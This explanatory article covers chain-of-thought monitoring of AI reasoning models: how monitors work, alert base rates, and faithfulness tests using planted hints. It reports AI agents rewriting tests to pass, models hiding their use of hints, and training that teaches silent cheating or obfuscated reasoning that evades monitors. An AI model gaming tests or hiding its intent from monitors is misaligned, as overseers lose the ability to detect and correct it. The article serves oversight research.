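# Chain-of-Thought Monitoring and Human Control over AI Development

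## What a chain of thought is and how it is monitored

Many current language models write out intermediate reasoning before they give an answer or take an action. This text is called the model's chain of thought (CoT). Chain-of-thought monitoring is a way of overseeing AI systems by reading this text, and developers use other AI models to check it for signs of cheating, deception or sabotage. The method matters most for AI agents, which run programs, edit files and use websites on someone's behalf, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. It also bears on whether people can keep control over AI development by setting its aims, approving its important steps and stopping it when something goes wrong.

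In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends chain-of-thought monitoring as one of several layers of defence. It cautions that a chain of thought may not match the computation inside the model, but points to evidence that the two often correlate.

### Tokens and written reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short chunk of text, usually a word or part of a word. The model is a very large network of numerical calculations that takes in all the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability. Software then picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A long answer takes thousands of these runs.

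A language model can do only a limited amount of calculation in each pass, but whatever it has already written becomes input for later passes, so it can write down an intermediate result and build on it. Tekofsky (2025), in *What's your AI thinking?*, compares the chain of thought to a scratch pad.

*Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for programmers who want to turn on this feature in its Claude models, gives a small example. A user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model writes out a few lines of working before it answers: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, so the divisor is 21. Each line after the first uses numbers from the line above it, so anyone who knows the method can check where the answer came from. A monitor relies on the written steps in much the same way, but it usually looks for signs of bad intentions as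 well as arithmetic errors.

In 2022 researchers found that they could get working of this kind from an ordinary chat model by adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the question. Developers later began using reinforcement learning to train language models to write a chain of thought before answering, and these are called reasoning models. OpenAI released two early ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Willison (2024) pointed out in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that their reasoning tokens were hidden from users. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, a response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

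### How training shapes the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores only the final result.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually detailed account of how this works. The model DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each training question, with the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. Simple rules set two equally weighted rewards, neither of which depended on what the reasoning contained. The first went to maths answers that matched the known solution and code that passed a set of tests. The second went to responses that put the reasoning in the right place.

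The procedure then compares each response with the other 15. If r is the reward for a response, its "advantage" is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all 16 have the right format, each correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the whole text of the correct responses, including the reasoning, more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable. So the reasoning changes a great deal over training even though nobody grades it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its responses grew much longer, with more checking and more changes of approach. Its reasoning also mixed English and Chinese, as might be expected when no reward favoured readable text.

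The main difference between a reasoning model and a chat model that a user has told to think step by step is the standards their reasoning has to meet. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that a chat model's step-by-step text is part of its answer, so it has to be as helpful and harmless as any other answer. A reasoning model's chain of thought is exempt from those standards, and training favours whatever text helps to reach a high-reward answer. On this view, training puts little pressure on the model to remove incriminating passages from its reasoning, and some pressure to keep useful ones.

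That argument is about incentives, and actual training is messier. When training the final DeepSeek-R1 model, DeepSeek-AI rewarded it for the proportion of words in its chain of thought that were in the target language, even though this slightly reduced performance. The safety reward assessed the entire response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness reward assessed only the final summary. So although the core method does not grade the reasoning, it isn't safe to assume that any particular model was trained that way.

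### One task through a monitor

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program so that all of its tests pass. The agent reads the code, writes some reasoning, edits a file, runs the tests, and repeats the process. The full record of these steps is its trajectory. After many failed repairs, the agent writes in its chain of thought that the quickest route is to rewrite the failing test so that it always passes. It then edits the test file, runs the tests and reports success.

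A monitor is a system, usually another language model, that receives a description of the behaviour to look for and some part of this trajectory. Its conclusions depend on which part it receives. If it receives only the actions, it can detect an edit to a test file, but the edit could be legitimate, since programmers often correct faulty tests. If it receives only the reasoning, it has the plan but can't confirm that the agent carried it out. If it receives both, it can match the plan to the edit. The monitor typically returns a suspicion score and a short explanation, and any score above a chosen threshold raises an alert.

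In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI reported catching models that subverted tests in coding tasks. A later, broader OpenAI evaluation found that monitors with access to the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors limited to actions and final outputs. The full paper, *Monitoring monitorability*, adds that a weak monitor overseeing a stronger agent gains more from extra computing time when it can read the agent's reasoning. This is encouraging for the prospect of supervising very capable models with less capable ones that people have better grounds to trust.

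After an alert, software can block the action, discard the attempt and have the agent try again, or pause the agent until a person has reviewed the action. To prevent harm rather than only report it afterward, a monitor has to read the trajectory before the action takes effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that run for hours or days. It reviews the whole trajectory, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would have approved. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the record and lets the agent continue if the alarm was false.

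Models do most of this reading because people cannot keep up. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cites a researcher who said, after the analysis of a break-in by OpenAI agents, that the agents generate too much activity for humans to monitor without more AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors during training, testing and deployment. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it monitors full trajectories, including chains of thought, when the model is used inside the company. It also extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model operates tools, which it said takes significant computing power. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder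 to monitor than its predecessor.

### Raw traces and summaries

The few lines of working about 1071 and 462 were, strictly speaking, a summary of a chain of thought. Anthropic states that its programming interface never returns the raw text. A different model summarizes the reasoning, and many newer models return no summary unless the programmer asks for one. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens of its hosted models and offers summaries on request. Its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how programmers should deal with the unedited text.

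Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons companies don't publish raw chains of thought: competitors could train their own models on the text, and it sometimes includes dangerous information. The Frontier Model Forum adds that publication would put developers under pressure to make the reasoning presentable, which would make it less useful as evidence.

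*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a summary of a chain of thought can drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor would want, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A developer's own monitors can read the raw trace, but the "thinking" shown to customers, journalists and independent researchers is usually a summary written by another model, so they cannot use it to check the developer's claims about the original.

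### Readable, faithful, and enough to go on

People often ask whether a chain of thought is "transparent", and the word runs together three separate questions.

One aspect of monitorability is legibility, or whether a person can read the chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a score from 0 to 4 for legibility and another for coverage, meaning whether the text includes all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Reasoning in a language the user does not know can score 0 for legibility and the maximum for coverage.

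Another question is whether the text is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer. A fluent and sensible explanation can leave out the consideration that determined the answer, and experiments since 2022 have shown that this happens. Neither of the two scores above measures faithfulness.

OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to "predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior", in this case from the chain of thought. A trace can omit a good deal and still reveal a plan to cheat. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, since even a complete trace is little help to a monitor too weak to follow it.

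Li and colleagues ran two case studies showing that a monitor can misjudge reasoning even when it is readable. In one, models analysed computer code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models judged the analyses. The jurors had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and even the reference answer. On 59 held-out cases from one model, the jury's verdicts matched the human labels 42% of the time, while a rule that labelled every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across three models, the jury caught only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. One analysis claimed that null characters inside a text string would make a program overflow its memory. All the jurors accepted this claim. Human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the text stop at the same null character. The samples are small, though, and checking a technical argument is harder than noticing a stated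 plan to cheat.

Their other study used hints that attributed an answer to an authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. The monitor's success was therefore no evidence that the reasoning had helped, let alone that it was faithful.

Davies and Bearman add two conditions for monitoring to be useful. First, the model must produce a chain of thought and need it for complex reasoning, since a model that can do without it can also misbehave without it. Second, monitors must learn something from reading it that they couldn't learn from the agent's actions alone.

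### What an alert is worth

Two numbers describe how well a monitor performs. The true-positive rate is the share of bad runs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable runs it flags. The share of flagged runs that are bad depends on both rates and on how common bad runs are.

In a hypothetical example, an agent carries out 1,000,000 runs, of which 100 are bad. The monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

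| | Runs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 90 |
| Acceptable | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Of 10,089 alerts, 90 are real, which is under 1%. In general, if b is the share of runs that are bad, the share of alerts that are real is

(true-positive rate × b) / (true-positive rate × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

If the model misbehaved in half the runs in a test set, about 99% of the same monitor's alerts would be real. A developer who quotes that figure tells the public very little about what share of alerts would be real in ordinary use, where misbehaviour is hopefully rare.

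In this example, reviewers get about 111 false alarms for every real one. At five minutes per alert, checking them all takes roughly 840 hours, or 21 forty-hour weeks for one person. Ten bad runs trigger no alert, so reviewers never see them. With so many false alarms, reviewers have every reason to start dismissing alerts at a glance, even though a real one can look much like the others.

With a higher threshold, the monitor raises fewer alerts but usually misses more bad runs. A second monitor could check the first one's alerts. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 181 alerts would remain, 81 of them real. Assuming independence is optimistic, since the same passage may well mislead both language models. If the first monitor blocked runs automatically instead of alerting a person, it would interrupt 9,999 legitimate runs in this example. OpenAI made the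 first version of its long-horizon monitor deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often.

When a reviewer finds one of the 90 real cases, someone must still have the authority and the technical means to stop the agent, withdraw the model or halt the training run that produced it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, therefore treats monitoring and enforcement as separate functions. The argument for human control over AI development concerns the authority and means to act on the evidence that monitoring supplies.

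## Tests of whether written reasoning is faithful, 2022 to 2026

The technique that first got language models to write out their steps also raised the hope that they could explain themselves. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave several models a few solved examples before each question. The standard examples showed only questions and answers, while the new ones also showed the working. Including the working more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

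Wei and colleagues suggested that a chain of thought offers "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", though they added that fully describing the computation behind an answer remained an open question. In their tests, the model did no better than with standard prompting when it wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, or when it wrote its reasoning after the answer. The written steps therefore did help the model get answers right on average, but they could still leave out whatever decided a particular answer.

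### Biased prompts and edited reasoning

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested for omissions of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models hard reasoning questions, with an irrelevant cue in the prompt that favoured one answer. According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, some prompts arranged the example answers in a positional pattern and others attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the favoured option, and their explanations gave other reasons without mentioning the cue.

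An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that if a bias changes the answer without showing up in the written reasoning, that reasoning cannot be the only path from question to answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from prompt to answer, one through the reasoning and a shortcut that bypasses it. A monitor reading the text cannot see the shortcut.

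In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues edited the model's reasoning and left the questions unchanged. They gave eight multiple-choice tests to a chat model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and sampled 100 chains of thought per question, which averaged about four sentences each.

In one experiment, researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. If the model gives the same answer with none of its reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning is probably post hoc, meaning the model wrote it after reaching its conclusion.

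In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let the model continue. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to work out what share of the whole people have at least four. It originally multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, which was one of the answer options. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning. The model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. It had evidently used the text, since it would otherwise have stuck with 7.2%.

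For each test, they plotted how often the edited reasoning led to the same answer as the original, and used the area above the curve as a score. A score of zero means the edits never changed the answer.

| Test | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake added | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
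| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the model's final answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the three science tests. On the logic questions, the answers depended heavily on the reasoning even though it barely improved them.

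Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the text helped the model in hidden ways. Dots in place of the reasoning didn't improve accuracy, which suggests that the model wasn't using the extra tokens for unwritten reasoning. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, so the benefit didn't come from a code in the wording. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) turns interventions like these into scores that developers could track during training.

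On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which retested the finding, the dependence peaked at 13 billion parameters in a model family ranging from 810 million to 175 billion. One plausible reason is that a model that can already answer a question has little need for written reasoning. If so, these experiments partly measure how hard the questions are for the model, and a low score on easy science questions is weak evidence of how much the same model would depend on its reasoning in a task it finds difficult.

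### Planted hints in reasoning models

The models in those early experiments were chat models. Chen and colleagues (2025), a team at Anthropic, took the question to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They planted hints in multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. There were six kinds:

- an opinion about the right answer from a user or expert
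- a claim that the model had chosen a certain option earlier
- a visual pattern that singled out an option
- metadata containing an answer
- a piece of grading code that revealed the expected answer
- a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer

Nobody can observe directly whether a model has used a hint, so the researchers inferred it from a change of answer. They compared the model's answer to the plain question with its answer to the hinted one. When the answer switched to the hinted option, they checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The faithfulness rate is then

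responses that switched to the hinted option and acknowledged the hint / all responses that switched to the hinted option

Cases where the model ignored the hint drop out, because there is no influence to report.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) uses the same kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. One of its questions asks what percentage of Americans said in 2019 that free media without government censorship was very important. Suppose that the model picks (D) when asked without a hint. The researcher then asks again, adding a claim that unauthorized access to the answer key has shown the answer to be (B), which is 60%. If the model now picks (B), the hint probably caused the change.

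The researcher then reads the reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, repeated the claim about the answer key in its chain of thought and concluded, "So we should answer B." Its visible answer was just the letter. DeepSeek-R1 cited the hint in its reasoning and also gave the answer key as the source of the figure in its visible answer. An unfaithful chain of thought might reach 60% by discussing American attitudes to the press, without mentioning the key.

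A switch to the hinted answer is good evidence that the hint influenced the model, but models also change their answers for no apparent reason. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) describes running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 GPQA questions without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included correct hints, the model could have seemed to use them on those 16 questions without saying so. Chen and colleagues corrected for guessing, but METR notes that their correction assumes the model is equally likely to guess any option, although it may have already ruled some out.

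### How often the reasoning acknowledges the hint

According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long, careful-looking chain of thought was not evidence of a complete one. Outcome-based reinforcement learning improved faithfulness a little, then the gains levelled off.

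Chen and colleagues separately tested reward hacking, using reinforcement learning that rewarded models for using the hints. The models came to use the hints more often, but their reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. A monitor reading those traces would have missed nearly all of the exploitation, which makes this the most worrying result in the study. It also seems to conflict with OpenAI's success in catching models that subverted coding tests. The most likely explanation is that following a hint takes no planning, while subverting a test suite usually takes several steps.

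Later studies suggest that the 25% and 39% figures are not fixed properties of the two models. In *Lie to Me*, Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Their reasoning acknowledged an influential hint 69.7% of the time on average, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model.

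The measured faithfulness rate also depends on the judge. Young's main judge was a Claude model, which decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, the Claude judge gave a faithfulness rate of 53.9% and the second method gave 97.3%. A trace can easily mention the professor and then present the answer as the model's own conclusion.

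Young found high acknowledgment rates with both methods for hints that involved breaking rules. The Claude judge found that the reasoning acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints about unauthorized access but only 35.5% of those that cited the model's own earlier answer. Young also describes work by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and saw a sharper split. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. These results are mildly encouraging for monitoring because the hints that most resembled misconduct were the most likely to appear in the reasoning, but the reward-hacking result of Chen and colleagues is a reason not to rely on this pattern.

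### Reasoning compared with answers

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* uses the same 12 models to examine how much of a hint's influence a reader would miss by seeing only the answer. It covers 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words associated with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

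| | Answer mentions hint | Answer omits hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Reasoning omits hint | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

In 55.4% of the 10,506 influenced cases, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither. Among the 9,222 cases where the reasoning mentioned the hint, the answer left it out 63.1% of the time. Someone reading only the answers would have found a mention in about a third of influenced cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the reasoning.

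The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers influenced by hints mentioned a hint.

Some of these omissions have ordinary explanations. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and in the models with the most omissions, the visible answer was often a single letter, which left no room to mention anything else. About 6.5% of cases also hit a limit on output length, which may have cut off some answers. Young hypothesizes that the pattern is a by-product of training that rewards correct answers.

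A few cases look like concealment. In one, GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its reasoning that it would not explicitly state that option D was false, "to avoid confusion".

Keyword matching is also imprecise. Young's list includes "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint. A model can also mention the hint without saying that it relied on it. On the other hand, the search would miss a paraphrase such as "the person who asked seems knowledgeable". The 11.8% is therefore a rough estimate of how often the written reasoning omitted the hint's influence.

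### The objection that a chain of thought is not an explanation

In July 2025, Barez, Wu and colleagues argued from the evidence of unfaithfulness that researchers should stop treating chains of thought as explanations. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, they contend that current chains of thought can mislead and are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". A chain of thought is not sufficient because it can look complete while omitting a factor that decided the answer, and it is not necessary because researchers can also study a network's internal calculations directly.

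Researchers commonly present chain of thought as a way to interpret a model. The full paper estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought did this, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. The last two samples are small, but misplaced trust in those fields could hurt people.

In one of Young's cases, DeepSeek-R1 answered a medical question about diabetes and urinary catheters that came with a hint pointing to option D. In its reasoning, the model noted that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. In its visible answer, it chose D and said that diabetic patients pass more dilute urine, so fewer minerals build up on the catheter. That argument appeared nowhere in the reasoning. A doctor who read only the answer would have seen a confident physiological explanation that the model had made up to fit the hint.

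In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava reply that the hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network's calculation is spread across a vast number of parts, so any short account in words must leave things out. They applied other measures of faithfulness to chains of thought that had failed a hint test on questions requiring several linked facts. In some models, more than half of these chains of thought counted as faithful by those measures. The models also mentioned the hint much more often when given more room to reason.

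The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning is fair, but it is less helpful when the missing detail is important. A trace that accurately describes nine considerations and omits a tenth is incomplete, but if the tenth was a leaked answer key, a monitor needed to see it.

### Clues that take work to use

METR largely accepts that chains of thought can be unfaithful, but argues that monitoring requires only enough evidence to detect the behaviour in question, not a full explanation. It suggests treating the chain of thought as a tool the model uses for memory and planning. On this view, the text should be most informative when the model needs to write things down to carry out the behaviour. That condition is also central to the case for preserving readable reasoning.

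The hints in the Anthropic tests were a poor way to check this, because a model doesn't have to work anything out to use a message that says the answer is (A). METR copied three kinds of hint from those tests and measured how often models could get the answer from them when they had to reply immediately. All three were trivial for every model it tested. A model can use such a hint in a single pass through the network, and has no particular reason to write about it.

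*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarizes results from Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), who used probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal numerical states. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted its use of a hint as accurately as a monitor that read the whole trace did.

METR therefore built 131 clues, many of which took some work to decode. One was a fake record of a code change that gave the expected answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR paired the clues with maths problems whose answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. It kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue, so a correct answer was strong evidence that the model had used the clue.

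METR scored the reasoning in two ways. Strict faithfulness required the model to acknowledge the clue. Relaxed faithfulness also accepted reasoning that showed every major step of decoding it. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. This reasoning fails the strict test because it falsely attributes the calculation to a dream, but it passes the relaxed test because it shows the steps.

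The models were unreliable on the strict test even with complex clues, but they almost never failed the relaxed test. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without a chain of thought, METR found only three in which a model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps, and suspected that some of those were labelling errors.

A separate detector, OpenAI's o3 model, had the harder task of deciding whether the model had used a clue at all. It saw the maths problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Even for clues that needed no reasoning, it detected about 99% of the runs that used them. When a model didn't mention the clue, the detector could still notice that it had failed to solve the problem and then given the right answer without deriving it.

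METR also challenged this result by having expert prompters from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, spend 119 hours trying to make the models hide their reasoning. One prompt told the model to speak like a caveman and claim that its answers came from trees and stars. The resulting traces gave this false source but still contained the arithmetic. The prompters made reasoning about easy clues less faithful, but they didn't manage this with hard clues. The disguised reasoning was also strange enough for the detector to flag.

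These results are good evidence that hint tests understate what a monitor can learn, but much weaker evidence that monitoring will catch real misconduct. METR had to instruct the models firmly to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored them, and those instructions may have made the clues easier to spot in the text. The runs without clues also used different and easier problems, which could have helped the detector tell the two groups apart. Prompting is also a limited test of whether a model can hide its reasoning, since training might teach it to do so far better.

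There would also be many false alarms in ordinary use. METR's rates would give about 99 real alerts and 38,000 false ones in the earlier example of 1,000,000 runs with 100 bad ones.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that information a model never mentions can nudge it towards a choice while its reasoning still looks sensible. According to the essay, such nudges can cause some harm but cannot sustain complex scheming, which takes planning. METR similarly expects writing a backdoor into a program to leave evidence in the chain of thought, because the task takes many steps. It is much less confident that there would be evidence of simple behaviour, such as letting an applicant's race affect the review of a CV or acting slightly differently during a safety test, because a model could do either without writing about it.

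## Catching cheating in training and the cost of penalising it, March 2025

Reward hacking means earning the training reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing what the developers intended. In the earlier example, the agent that rewrote a failing test was reward hacking.

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, the research behind the company's announcement that it had caught models subverting coding tests. They found that a monitor built on a weaker model detected the cheating much better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when they added the monitor's verdict to the reward, the agent could learn to keep cheating while revealing less of it in its reasoning.

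### How a penalty can hide cheating

A grader that only counts passing tests gives a rewritten test the same score as a repaired program. Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a repair that is too hard for it, and training compares each attempt with the group average, as in the DeepSeek-R1 method. Twelve attempts fail without cheating, and four pass by cheating. In three of those four, the agent states its plan to cheat in its reasoning. At this stage, all four get the full reward whether or not the agent stated its plan, so training reinforces them equally, making both the cheating and the reasoning that led to it more probable.

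A developer with a working monitor has an obvious remedy, which is to cancel the reward whenever the monitor flags the reasoning. In this hypothetical group, the monitor flags the three stated plans:

| Type of attempt | Number | Advantage without penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | 12 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Cheating, plan stated | 3 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Cheating, plan not stated | 1 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

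The penalty applies to the statement of intent, because that is what the monitor can read. An attempt can avoid it either by not cheating or by not stating the plan. In this example, honest attempts never succeed, so only attempts that cheat without stating the plan still have a positive advantage, and that advantage more than doubles. Training therefore reinforces silent cheating even if the model has no wish to deceive anyone. If the model could sometimes do the repair properly, those attempts would also receive the full reward, and the penalty might well reduce the cheating.

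Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, deliberately produced a model of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on short Python problems. The reward favoured code that passed a set of revealed tests and reasoning that a monitor did not flag. They counted an attempt as a hack if its code passed the revealed tests but failed the full set. They trained three copies and kept the one that hacked most.

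On 192 new problems with four attempts each, 663 of the 768 attempts were hacks. The monitor, which read only the reasoning, flagged 9 of them, or 1.4%. It also flagged 3 of the other 105 attempts, or 2.9%, so a flagged attempt was slightly less likely to be a hack than an unflagged one. A monitor with those error rates is useless, although this is a small model and the worst of three, and the definition of a hack would also cover an honest attempt that failed the extra tests.

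A developer watching only the alerts could easily mistake a falling alert rate for success. The rate falls whether the model has stopped cheating or has only stopped writing about it, and the developer needs a separate check, such as tests the model has never seen, to know which has happened.

### Indirect pressure on the reasoning

Developers can put pressure on a chain of thought without grading it, partly because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two kinds of "feedback spillover", a term from Marks and colleagues. In parametric spillover, training changes weights that the model also uses to write its reasoning, so a habit learned for answers carries over. Conditional spillover happens because the contents of the reasoning and the answer tend to go together. If training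 penalises any mention of cheating in the answer, reasoning that leads to such a mention also becomes less common. In either case, the model may keep cheating while mentioning it less in its reasoning.

Human raters can unintentionally add to the pressure. If a rater sees the reasoning beside the answer and lowers the score because the reasoning looks alarming, the rater has graded the reasoning, even if the instructions were to grade only the answer.

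Length penalties work differently. Reasoning tokens cost money, so developers have a good reason to reward short chains of thought. Anwar and colleagues tested a penalty that applies only when every response in a group is correct, and only to responses longer than the median:

reward = 1 − (length − median length) / (longest length − median length)

If the median response has 600 tokens and the longest has 1,000, a response of 800 tokens gets 0.5 and the longest gets 0. The formula does not measure misconduct, but a short chain of thought can be enough for the task and still leave out information a monitor would need.

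After 200 training steps, the median length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning on one set of science questions had fallen from 681 tokens to 230. A judge model rated the reasoning for legibility and coverage, and the researchers combined the two ratings into a score out of 4. The score fell modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition maths. But accuracy on the competition maths fell from 78% to 59%, so the training seems to have removed some reasoning that the model needed.

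Repairing training tasks can also favour misbehaviour that monitors miss. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks misalignment flags during reinforcement learning and uses them in deciding whether to continue or modify the training. Closing a loophole found this way is better than penalising what the model writes, because no later attempt can use the loophole, whether or not the model writes about it. But engineers can close only the loopholes they find, and after many rounds a disproportionate share of those left will be ones that models exploit without writing anything the monitor recognises. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, gives a similar warning about selecting against the reward hacking that developers happen to observe. This pressure is probably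 much weaker than the pressure from penalising every attempt, since it acts through a few engineering decisions instead of millions of scores.

Even training on documents about monitors can change a model's reasoning. Anwar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Haskins and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on synthetic documents. The first documents taught the model to conceal product defects from customers. Later ones described a chain-of-thought monitor and the threat of shutdown if the monitor detected reasoning about concealment. The model kept denying defects, and its reasoning became harder for a monitor to interpret, although the documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning and no reward acted on the chain of thought.

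### The norm against grading reasoning

Developers cannot remove all of this indirect pressure, but they can avoid grading the reasoning directly. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum recommended this as an industry norm: "All else equal, prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice.'" It asked developers to avoid, "where appropriate", training the chain of thought for purposes other than producing better outputs and actions. It also warned that monitoring is fragile, citing Baker and colleagues and a July 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues.

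OpenAI was more specific in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 28 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines say that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. They also recommend adjusting graders to penalise models that try to exploit their test environments. Together, these recommendations let graders penalise cheating they can detect from a model's actions, while preserving its reasoning as evidence for monitors.

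Under this arrangement, cheating that shows only in the reasoning earns its full reward until somebody repairs the task. A developer who follows the norm therefore accepts some extra misbehaviour in training in return for a better chance of knowing about it.

### Accidental breaches

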